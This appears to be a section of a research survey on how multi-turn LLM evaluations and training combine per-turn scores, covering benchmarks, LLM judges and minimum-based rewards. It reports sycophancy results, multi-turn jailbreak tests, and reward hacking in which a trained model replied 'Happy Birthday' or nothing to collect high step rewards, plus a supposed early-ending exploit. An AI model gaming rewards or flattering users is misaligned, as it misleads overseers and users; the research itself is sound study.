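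This effect can be large. On Multi-IF, the instruction-following test, GLM-5 scores 7.13% when the minimum is taken within and across turns. It scores 95.05% when the maximum is taken in both steps, so that following one instruction in one turn is enough for full marks. GPT-5.4 scores 55.44% and 100% under the same two rules. The gap between the models is therefore about 48 points under the strictest rule and about 5 under the most lenient one.

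Multi-IF (Yun He and colleagues, 2024) averages scores across turns. Its 4,501 conversations have about three turns each, and the model's earlier replies stay in its context, so one mistake can lower the scores of several turns. Averaging then counts the same mistake more than once, while taking the minimum counts only its worst effect.

Taking the minimum also magnifies the effect of incidental test settings. The toolkit's developers limited every reply to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that reasons at length may run out of space in one reply and score poorly on the whole conversation. Four of the five models that reasoned before answering scored below 35% on Multi-IF when scored by their minimum across turns, and the token limit may be partly why.

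Taking the minimum turn score doesn't keep a benchmark hard for long. MT-Bench-101 uses the minimum, and current models still score high on it. It also barely separates strong models, scoring 0.03 on a measure of separation where anything below 0.2 is minimal. Multi-IF scores 0.40 on the same measure.

### When one bad reply is enough

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum rule from MT-Bench-101, so a dialogue's score is its lowest turn score. The benchmark has 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, in which a user spends 3 to 10 turns trying to get something harmful out of the model, for example through role play or a false argument. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 10 on whether the model spots the risk, handles it safely and keeps to its position.

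Cao and colleagues justify this by human intuition, as Bai and colleagues did. The analysis they cite found that experts and the judge model agreed more than 80% of the time, but it didn't compare the minimum with any other rule. Safety is a better reason, because someone who wants instructions for a crime needs only one reply that gives them, even if the other nine are refusals.

Even when each dialogue is scored by its lowest-scoring turn, the way dialogue scores are combined can change which model looks safer. Cao and colleagues count a score below 7 as a successful attack, and ChatGPT-4o was the safest of their models by that measure. But it averaged 7.33 over all the safety categories and abilities, while the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B averaged 7.44. The two rankings can differ because a count of failures doesn't reflect how far each score is from 7, while very safe dialogues can offset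 unsafe ones in an average.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports, is another failure that later replies may not repair. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in 500 scenarios. In each, a simulated user sends five messages and presses the assistant to agree. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and gives it one score from 1 (a pass) to 4 (the worst).

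The most severe episode sets the score, and a later hedge or apology doesn't lower it. The judge looks for sentences that the user could paste somewhere or act on, such as "went as planned" in a newsletter about a failed event. This rule makes some practical sense because the user may have sent the newsletter before the apology arrives. The one exception is that a conversation passes if the first reply drafts a public statement and later replies explicitly withdraw it.

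Repetition can make a FIGS score worse, so FIGS isn't a strict minimum. A flattering claim repeated after the user pushes back gets a 4, even if it would have got a 3 on its own. Under a strict minimum, making the claim five times would score the same as making it once.

Under an ordinary system prompt, the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested failed 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would miss most of them. The figure would be 80% if failures were equally likely in all five replies, so sycophancy seems to build up under pressure.

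### Counting only the last reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores only the final reply. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which the user is in a crisis involving suicide or self-harm, 419 of them with more than one turn. Each conversation has a list of criteria for a good reply, such as naming a crisis line. Three judge models read the whole conversation but apply the criteria only to the last reply. Rein and colleagues argue that meeting a criterion only in an earlier, abandoned turn doesn't help the user.

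This is debatable, because the user can still scroll up and read the earlier replies. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis but left out a resource that the clinician wanted. In 21% of those with several turns, an earlier reply had offered a way to get human help that the last reply didn't repeat. The rule can also be too lenient, since a harmful suggestion in the first reply doesn't lower the score if the last reply is good.

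Rein and colleagues also tried giving credit for a criterion if any reply met it, which means taking the maximum for each criterion. This marked another 13.5% of criteria as met. Agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%, and kappa fell from 0.810 to 0.612. But the clinicians were told to grade the last reply, so the last-turn rule was bound to match them better. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows only that the judges applied the rule faithfully, not that it is the right rule. Clinicians judging the whole conversation might have agreed with either rule.

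### Can people agree on which turn was bad?

Models scored lower on the multi-turn conversations in DistressBench than on the single-turn ones (68.5% against 74.2%). To find out whether the models were getting worse from turn to turn, Rein and colleagues had three clinicians judge how safe each of 492 replies was, on a three-point scale, and whether it was fit to send. The clinicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, although they had reached 0.64 on the detailed criteria for the last reply. Rein and colleagues withdrew the analysis, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

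Kappa can be low because nearly all the labels are the same. On criteria about not moralising at the user, for example, the clinicians gave the same verdict 85.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.206 because about 90% of the replies met these criteria. The turn labels may have had the same problem if nearly all the replies were safe.

That wouldn't fix the minimum rule, though. Suppose each clinician rejects 5% of replies as unfit to send. At a kappa of 0.05, two clinicians would still agree on 91% of replies, but when one rejected a reply, the other would reject it only about 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The mean would hardly change with the choice of clinician, because both reject the same share of replies. But the minimum depends on which replies get the low labels, so a conversation's score would depend mostly on who labelled it.

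People may find it easier to rate the worst part of a conversation directly. When three annotators rated whole transcripts for FIGS, two of them gave sycophancy scores within one point of each other 92% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-point scale, and they gave the same score only about half the time. Still, whole-transcript ratings are a more promising basis for a worst-reply rule than the turn labels in DistressBench.

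### Weighting the turns by position

The weights in *Enjoy Your Talk* are meant to reflect the idea that early turns shape a user's impression most. Each of the first two turns gets a weight $\alpha$, and the remaining turns share $1 - 2\alpha$ equally. The main results use $\alpha = 0.10$ and conversations of up to ten turns. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn therefore gets a weight of 0.10, and the weighted score is just the mean. In a five-turn conversation, the first two turns still get 0.10 each, but the other three get about 0.27 each, so the early turns count less than the later ones.

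An ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time, compares $\alpha$ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for 17 models. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the empathy scores of 16 models by up to 3 points out of 100, because the judge rated their first two replies less empathetic than the later ones. *Enjoy Your Talk* presents these lower early scores as confirmation that early turns deserve separate treatment. But the scores only show that the early replies were worse, and users could still care more about the later ones.

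According to the accompanying text, no two models change places, but the table contains a few tiny swaps. For example, Gemma-4-31B leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.2 points at the lowest setting and trails it by 0.2 at the highest. With 100 conversations per group, differences of less than about one point mean little.

### Completing the whole conversation

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports both an average score and a strict score. Each of its 2,620 conversations opens with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is. The assistant has to find out which sport and team the user means, look up the answer with software tools, and then handle two follow-up requests. A judge model passes or fails each of the three requests. The strict score requires all three to pass, which is the same as the minimum rule when every score is a pass or a fail.

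The best assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. If success on each request had been independent of the others, it would have completed about $0.696^3 \approx 34\%$ of conversations. Failures therefore cluster somewhat, either because some problems are harder or because an assistant that finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding.

The two scores rank the nine models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Changing what the judge assessed made much more difference. Gholami and colleagues also had the judge rate each conversation for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, and the ranking by overall quality correlated at only 0.23 with the ranking by completed requests. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality and second to last for completed requests. Benchmark designers should probably check that the turn scores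 measure the right thing before worrying about how to aggregate them.

ToolTurns also gave its judge only the tool results for the current request, so the judge might fail an assistant that correctly reused a result from an earlier request. Such an error takes away a third of the conversation's score under the average, but can take away all of it under the strict score.

### Longer conversations have lower minimums

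The benchmarks score very different numbers of replies, which affects the minimum much more than the mean.

| Benchmark | Rule | Scored replies per conversation | Earlier replies the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench-101 | Minimum | About 2.6 | Prepared |
| SafeDialBench | Minimum | 3 to 10 | Prepared |
| FIGS | Most severe episode | 5, judged together | Its own |
| Multi-IF | Mean | About 3 | Its own |
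| DistressBench | Last turn | 1 | Its own |
| *Enjoy Your Talk* | Position-weighted | Up to 10 | Its own |
| ToolTurns | Mean, and all requests passed | 3 requests | Its own |

If each reply fails independently with probability $p$, a share $(1-p)^T$ of $T$-turn conversations have no failures. At the 5% rate used earlier, that is 60% of ten-turn conversations and 36% of twenty-turn ones. An assistant would have to halve its failure rate to 2.5% to do as well over twenty turns as over ten.

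The effect is weaker when failures cluster in some conversations. Suppose an assistant never fails in half of its conversations and fails on 10% of replies in the other half, so its overall failure rate is still 5%. Then 67% of ten-turn conversations and 56% of twenty-turn conversations have no failures.

Very long conversations can make an assistant look very bad by this standard. A companion set to DistressBench has 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one model misbehave. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20. If failures were independent, a model that failed in only about 6% of its replies would fail in about 90% of conversations this long. The testers labelled only whole conversations, so we can't tell how many replies were bad.

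Differences in conversation length can also distort comparisons within a benchmark. In SafeDialBench, an attack that takes ten turns gives the model more chances to score badly than an attack that takes three. If some attack methods tend to take more turns, they may look more effective partly for that reason.

### Scoring errors lower the minimum too

A judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean, as we saw with document summaries, and the distortion grows with the number of turns.

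Suppose all the replies in a conversation are equally good, and the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the lowest of three scores will be 0.85 points below the true value, and the lowest of ten will be 1.54 points below. If every reply in a ten-turn conversation deserves an 8, the expected minimum is about 6.5, while the expected mean is still 8.

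These errors lower the minimum score more when turns are equally good than when one is much worse than the rest. Conversation B from earlier has a true score of 6 on every turn, but with one point of noise, its expected minimum is about 4.8. Conversation A has one reply worth 2 and four worth 8 or 9, so the 2 is almost always the lowest score and the expected minimum stays at 2. The true minimums are four points apart, but the expected ones differ by only 2.8. Under the minimum rule, a consistently decent assistant therefore gets less credit than it would without noise.

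### Making the minimum more reliable

Researchers can reduce the effect of noise by scoring every reply several times. Averaging four independent scores halves the error, so the expected drop in a ten-turn conversation falls from 1.54 points to 0.77. Researchers have to average the scores for each reply before taking the minimum. If they take the minimum of each round of scoring and average the minimums, the drop stays at 1.54.

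Repeated scoring doesn't help much if the judge misreads a reply in the same way every time, so it's better to use different judges. Rein and colleagues use three and take the majority verdict on each criterion. If one judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, it will fail about 18% of flawless ten-turn conversations. A majority of three such judges will fail about 1%, if their mistakes are independent.

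A low percentile is less sensitive to conversation length than the minimum is. The tenth percentile of the turn scores, for example, is roughly the second-lowest score in a twenty-turn conversation. If the replies are equally good and the scores have one point of noise, the tenth percentile settles at about 1.3 points below the true value as conversations get longer. The minimum keeps falling, to 1.87 points below at twenty turns and 2.51 at a hundred. But in a three-turn conversation the tenth percentile is practically the minimum, and in a twenty-turn conversation it can miss a single disastrous reply. It may be a reasonable summary of how helpful a conversation was, but it would be a poor way to check for dangerous medical advice.

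The simplest solution to the length problem is to fix the number of scored turns, as in FIGS and ToolTurns. When real conversations vary in length, researchers can either limit comparisons to conversations of equal length or convert the share of conversations without a failure into a rate per turn. If 60% of ten-turn conversations have no failures, the rate of good replies is $0.60^{1/10} \approx 95\%$. This assumes that failures are independent, and the result is too high if they cluster in the same conversations. For the best assistant in ToolTurns, the same calculation gives $0.398^{1/3} \approx 74\%$, but it actually completed 69.6% of the requests.

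If people can't agree on which turns were bad, getting reliable scores takes many raters. If a kappa of 0.05 is treated as the reliability of one clinician, a standard formula for combining raters implies that about 44 clinicians would have to label each reply to reach a reliability of 0.7. Asking more concrete questions would probably reduce the number needed. When the clinicians in DistressBench judged whether a conversation's last reply gave the right crisis resources, their kappa was 0.77.

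## Do AI judges and reward models notice a single bad turn?

Strong LLM judges usually find a single flawed reply when they are told there is one. Weaker judges often miss it, and reward models get little training in finding one. A missed flaw, like a false alarm, distorts the minimum score more than the mean, but it raises the minimum instead of lowering it.

A judge that scores a whole conversation also has to decide how far one bad reply should lower the score. Much less is known about how LLM judges do this.

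### One flaw in one turn

*RankJudge* tests LLM judges on pairs of conversations about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. In one conversation, every reply is good. In the other, one reply has one of seven flaws:

- It contradicts an earlier reply.
- It evades the question with plausible detail.
- It buries the answer in a muddled paragraph.
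- It invents an answer that the document doesn't contain.
- It ignores an instruction that the user gave earlier.
- It answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant.
- It refuses a question that the document answers.

GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations from turn-by-turn plans, with instructions to make the flaw invisible to someone skimming. The user puts the assistant under the same kind of pressure in both, so a judge can't find the flaw just by looking for the harder question. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer to an unanswerable question, the user also asks an unanswerable question in the good conversation, but the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

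GPT-5.5 also checked that each plan made sense, that the flaw appeared only in the planned turn, and that the document supported every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The developers then dropped 118 pairs on which the 21 judges were all right or all wrong. They checked 120 of the rest by hand and removed 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels. Finally, they removed the 34 hardest pairs because bad labels were most common there, leaving 652.

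For each pair, a judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. *RankJudge* reports the results as ratings, like those of chess players, with judges and pairs on one scale. A judge rated $R_j$ gets a pair rated $R_q$ right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}.$$

The *RankJudge* project page recommends reading the ratings only as a ranking, but the formula gives a rough estimate of accuracy. The table shows this estimate for three of the flaws, using pairs of median difficulty.

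| Judge | Rating | Missed clarification (1525) | Refusal or invented answer (849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

Adding up these probabilities for all 21 judges suggests that about 19 got the median refusal or invented answer right, but only about 10 got the median missed clarification right. Refusals are easy to spot, and a judge can check an invented answer against the document. To catch a missed clarification, a judge has to realise that the user's question had two meanings, even though the reply may look good.

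Disorganised replies were almost as hard, with about 11 judges right on the median pair. In one example, a user wrongly believes that a paper's main contribution was a new algorithm. The good reply opens with the correction, while the disorganised one starts with a learning rate and gives the same correction halfway through the paragraph.

These figures probably understate how often judges find the bad turn, because a judge that names the wrong type of flaw gets no credit. In one pair with an unnecessary refusal, gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and the right turn but called the flaw evasion. Weak judges often defaulted to that label.

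*RankJudge* gives full results for one pair of conversations, about an annual report by the agricultural company Monsanto. Seventeen of the 21 judges picked the better conversation, but four of those 17 blamed the wrong turn. A judge can therefore prefer the right conversation even when it would score the wrong turn lowest. The paper doesn't report how often judges picked the right conversation but blamed the wrong turn overall.

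In other ways, the test is easier than ordinary judging. The prompt states that the worse conversation has exactly one problematic reply, which nobody knows in advance about a real conversation. Judges also seem to do better on conversations they wrote themselves. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, it rose from 11th place to 3rd, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

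### Why single flaws can't separate the minimum from the mean

A judge that averages the turns would pass this test, and so would one that scores only the worst turn. If three replies score 8, 8 and 8, and a flaw lowers the second to 3, the mean falls to 6.3 and the minimum falls to 3, so the flawless conversation scores higher under both rules. A judge that scores only the last turn would fail, because the last reply scores 8 in both conversations. To tell whether a judge uses the minimum or the mean, researchers need pairs that the two rules rank differently, such as Conversation A, with its one terrible reply, and Conversation B, with its five mediocre ones.

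The size of the drop can also help show whether a judge averages over replies. In a second test, judges read the conversations from 100 pairs one at a time and scored each from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawless conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. Averaging the scores of individual replies can't produce so large a gap in a three-turn conversation, because one bad reply can lose at most 9 points, which lowers the mean by 3.

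However, the judges used a scoring guide that weighted the worst turn heavily. Conversations with one moderate flaw were to get 4 to 6, and those with a severe flaw or several problems 1 to 3, however good the other replies were. The result shows that a strong judge can follow such a guide, but not that it would score this way without one. The three weakest judges had gaps of less than 1 point, so they either missed the flaws or didn't follow the guide. Repeating the test with a plain request for an overall score would show what judges do by default.

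### Noticing a fault without counting it

A judge may notice a bad turn but not reflect it in its verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, while the automatic quality check failed none of the conversations.

The LLM judge detected more problems than this suggests. It commented on a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these comments described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The quality check used none of these scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The zero therefore resulted mostly from how the company connected the judge to the quality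 check, and other systems may not have the same fault.

The judge did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than on faults that depended on earlier turns. In one conversation, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A judge that sees only that turn could find nothing wrong with a cheerful confirmation, and the minimum rule can't help if the most dangerous reply gets a high score.

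Judges also differ in how many turns they flag as bad. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared several judges with human annotators. GPT-5.1 flagged too few misunderstandings and too many repetitions, while Claude Opus 4 flagged too many turns for most types of problem. All the judges' results still correlated with the human annotations. A judge that flags too many turns can therefore rank conversations sensibly but still give nearly every long one a low minimum score.

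### Reward models and the final turn

Most preference data teach a reward model little about early turns. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so any reward or penalty for the shared history cancels out, and these pairs can't teach the model whether an earlier reply was excellent or terrible. In *PRISM-X* (2026), by contrast, human participants' ratings fell most when a model failed in the first turn and hardly at all when it first failed in the third turn or later. However, these failures seem to have been missing or broken outputs rather than poor answers.

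To fill this gap, Li and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They cut existing conversations at random points and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue each one twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In one continuation, the assistant answers normally. In the other, the assistant rewrites each request as a related but different one and answers that instead. The rewritten request doesn't appear in the transcript. For example, a user who asks how to get wine out of wool might get good advice on getting it out of cotton.

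Adding about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 85.7% to 87.2% on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%. Li and colleagues also had the old and new reward models choose the replies in simulated three-turn conversations, from two, four or eight candidates each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations the new model had guided, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates.

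No people took part in that comparison, and the model that judged it had also written the extra training pairs. The candidates at each turn shared the same history, so the reward models only had to choose between last replies. The test therefore doesn't show whether the new model scores a conversation lower for an early mistake.

A reward model can't learn how to weigh one bad turn from the new pairs, either, because every new reply in the rejected conversation is poor, which lowers both the mean and the minimum. Pairs with a single early flaw, like those in *RankJudge*, would be more useful if their labels are right. *RankJudge* trained a small model as a judge on 100 pairs at a time, and the model did more than twice as well after training on pairs from the easier 60% as on pairs from the hardest 20%, where bad labels were most common.

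### Average risk in mental-health conversations

LLM judges may rate a conversation by the average of its turns, even when a single reply is dangerous. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play users with psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. LLM judges scored the risk of single turns and of whole conversations from 1 to 10. The mean turn score correlated at 0.87 with the conversation score.

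If the judge averages risk across turns, it can miss serious failures. The conversations had a median of eight turns. In a conversation of that length, seven harmless replies with a risk of 1 and one dangerous reply with a risk of 9 have a mean of 2, so the conversation would be rated safer than one with a steady risk of 3.

But a judge that bases its score on the worst turn could have produced almost the same correlation, because the worst score and the mean usually rise and fall together, as we saw earlier. High scores are bad here, so the worst turn is the one with the *highest* score. Weilnhammer and colleagues don't report how well that score correlates with the conversation score.

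Risky replies also tended to cluster. When Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply with a risk score of 7 or more and replaced it with a safer one, the chatbot's replies were less risky over the next five turns. A conversation with one dangerous turn was therefore likely to have a high average risk too.

Both sets of scores also came from Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 for the turns and Opus 4.5 for the conversations, so shared tendencies may have raised the correlation. The conversation scores don't seem peculiar to Claude, since GPT-5.2's scores on the main dimension of risk correlated at 0.91 with those of Opus. On single turns, Sonnet's scores correlated at only 0.49 with clinicians' ratings, and the clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other. Rein and colleagues likewise found that clinicians agreed very little when they labelled crisis conversations turn by turn,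 although they agreed much better on detailed criteria for the last reply.

A better test would use the group of conversations in which the risk rose and then fell, so the mean came down while the worst turn stayed as bad as before. Checking whether the conversation scores in this group followed the mean or the worst turn would help show whether the judge averages.

### Agreement with people on whole dialogues

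Developers can also train a model to predict overall quality directly. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, had five language models compare about 11,000 pairs of dialogues. They trained a small evaluator, MTDEval, to predict the judges' preferences while estimating how reliable each judge was. They tested it on 600 everyday dialogues that five researchers had rated as whole conversations.

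| Evaluator | Linear correlation with people | Rank correlation | Correct choices between two dialogues, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval | 0.662 | 0.523 | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.440 | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 | 0.460 | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.669 | 0.396 | 80.7% |

MTDEval did about as well as much larger models of its time and took a tenth of a second per dialogue. When ties counted, its accuracy fell to 65.3%, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 68.0%. The rank correlations are lower than the linear ones, perhaps because the evaluators could tell the few very bad dialogues from the rest but had trouble ordering the good ones.

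The researchers didn't rate individual turns, so we can't tell whether they or MTDEval followed the worst one.

Newer judges can match people closely on narrower questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 graded 37 conversations as pass or fail. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.97 against human verdicts, compared with 0.94 when people were scored against each other. With so few conversations, that difference could easily be chance.

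Specific questions can help a struggling judge. Scale AI found that models of GPT-4o's generation agreed poorly with people when judging replies in its MultiChallenge benchmark from the full conversation. The models failed more than half of the benchmark's tasks themselves, which may be why they couldn't spot other models' failures. Scale AI therefore gave the judge separate criteria for each conversation. Gupta and Siegel later switched the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro because it matched human ratings better (*MultiChallenge Update*).

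### What an overall score can replace

Developers can use a judge's overall score instead of human readers to compare assistants or pick the better of two conversations, if they have checked the judge against people on similar conversations. They still need to check every reply when one mistake could do serious harm. A low average risk across eight replies could mean that all eight were nearly harmless, or that seven were fine and one told the user to stop taking a medicine.

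The developer can tell these cases apart by having the judge score every reply in the context of the earlier turns, and reporting the worst score separately from the overall one. Strong judges find many kinds of flaw well enough to make this worthwhile, although the worst score will be noisier than the mean.

An LLM judge's overall score also can't replace evidence about how users weigh turns. A scoring guide like the one in *RankJudge* makes a good judge base its overall score on the worst turn, whether or not users do the same. An assistant trained on those scores learns to satisfy the guide.

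## How does a minimum reward change what a model learns?

Training on the minimum teaches a model to avoid its worst replies, because several good replies can no longer make up for a bad one. The main evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, where Cheng and colleagues found that training on the sum of the step scores collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum produced good models. But a strict minimum penalises the good replies that came before a bad one and doesn't reward good replies after it.

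### Adding up future rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives rewards for them, and becomes more likely to produce replies like the ones that did well. A reply can also affect later turns, so most methods don't judge it by its own reward alone. They use the return, which adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

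Here $r_i$ is the reward for turn $i$, and $n$ is the number of turns. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice of return is one way to address credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much to reward or penalise each turn for the outcome of the whole conversation.

Conversation A has scores of 9, 8, 2, 8 and 9. Subtracting 5 from each gives a poor reply a negative reward.

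| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Return, sum with $\gamma = 1$ | 11 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Return, sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ | 5.01 | 2.54 | −1.16 | 4.60 | 4 |
| Return, minimum | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the terrible third reply has a return of 4 because two good replies follow it. The excellent last reply has the same return. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls this a structural bias that lets a few high-reward steps compensate for incorrect ones.

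Most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, and reinforce a reply only if its return is higher, so a positive return doesn't necessarily teach the model to repeat a reply. If the baseline is specific to the third turn, the sum works properly. A typical reply worth 3 would have had a return of 10, so the bad reply falls 6 short and becomes less likely. If the baseline is one number for the whole conversation, such as the average return of 6.6, the third and fifth replies both fall 2.6 short, and the model learns to avoid the excellent fifth reply as strongly as the terrible third one, only because the fifth came last.

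*MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model to plan a car's path over several turns, avoids this by comparing each turn's score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts. A bad turn then gets a penalty even if the rest of the attempt went well. But a turn gets no credit for making later turns better.

### The minimum as a return

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. They noticed that researchers were already using the minimum to choose between finished solutions. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, would rate many solutions to the same problem, and the researchers would pick the one whose worst step scored highest. In training, however, they added the step scores up. PURE uses the minimum in training too, so the model tries to maximise

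$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big],$$

the expected reward of the worst step. If step $w$ is the worst, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The turns before the worst one get the same penalty as it does because they led the model to it. The turns after it get 0 because they can't change the minimum. In Conversation A, the first three turns each get −3 and the last two get 0.

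In practice, PURE uses the soft minimum. It multiplies each reward by its soft-minimum weight,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i,$$

and then adds up the new rewards in the usual way. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its reward, and the sums become the returns above. This makes the method easy to adopt, since the rest of the training code can stay the same.

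Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training, with three planning steps followed by six working steps. With the plain sum, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all the working steps have negative returns. A model trained on these returns will plan more and solve less, until it only plans. With the soft minimum at $\tau = 1$, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

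PURE was less precise in training than the illustration suggests. Cheng and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1. At that temperature, the same rewards give about −0.66 to each of the first five steps, so the three sound planning steps get the same penalty as the first wrong step. The last two steps, which also have negative rewards, get almost no penalty.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 competition-style problems. They compared three sources of reward: step scores from a process reward model, a check of the final answer, and step scores combined with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests. All runs with step scores used the minimum score.

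| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(The published average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only is 49.3, but the five scores beside it average 48.3.)

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25 when it used the sum of the rewards instead of the minimum. By step 80, the model's average accuracy was around 30, well below its starting accuracy. Adding answer checks didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

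This is strong evidence against the plain sum, but it doesn't show that the minimum is better than the mean. Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the sum, which can keep growing as a solution gets longer. Neither the mean nor the minimum can grow this way, so the mean might also have prevented some of the damage, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test it.

Training with step scores and the minimum also took about 30% as many training steps as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the tests. This speedup probably comes more from the step scores than from the minimum, because a check of the final answer gives the model one piece of feedback per solution, while a process reward model scores every step.

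Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems helped all three models. The largest gain, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came almost entirely from one small competition test, AMC23, where its accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Its average on the other four tests rose by only 0.6 points. The other two models gained about 2.5 points on those four tests, so the benefit doesn't depend on AMC23 alone.

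### Reward hacking under the minimum

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The minimum delayed it but didn't prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, the reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

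The process reward model scores each step using only that step and the text before it. A polite remark such as "Happy Birthday" contains no mathematical error, so it can score well, and if it is the only step, its score is also the minimum. Answer checks help because such a remark never gives the correct answer.

If the reward is the lowest score across turns, an assistant could exploit it by ending the conversation early, since another turn can lower the minimum but never raise it. It might stop asking useful questions or discourage the user from following up. A sum of positive scores instead encourages the assistant to prolong the conversation, since every extra turn adds to the total.

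Cheng and colleagues also saw a model put its entire solution into one very long step because the baseline penalised solutions with many steps. They fixed this by changing the baseline. In another run, with step rewards doubled, training collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions. Both failures came from errors elsewhere in the reward, which a minimum reward doesn't protect against.

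The process reward model seems to matter at least as much as the minimum. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code on the same three models with two new process reward models. They trained one the usual way, on human labels of which steps were wrong, and the other without labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step.

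With the ordinary reward model, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, even though it used the minimum reward. With the unlabelled reward model, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training with no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why the unlabelled one worked better, so a developer can't yet rely on the same result with a reward model for conversations.

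### From steps in a proof to turns in a conversation

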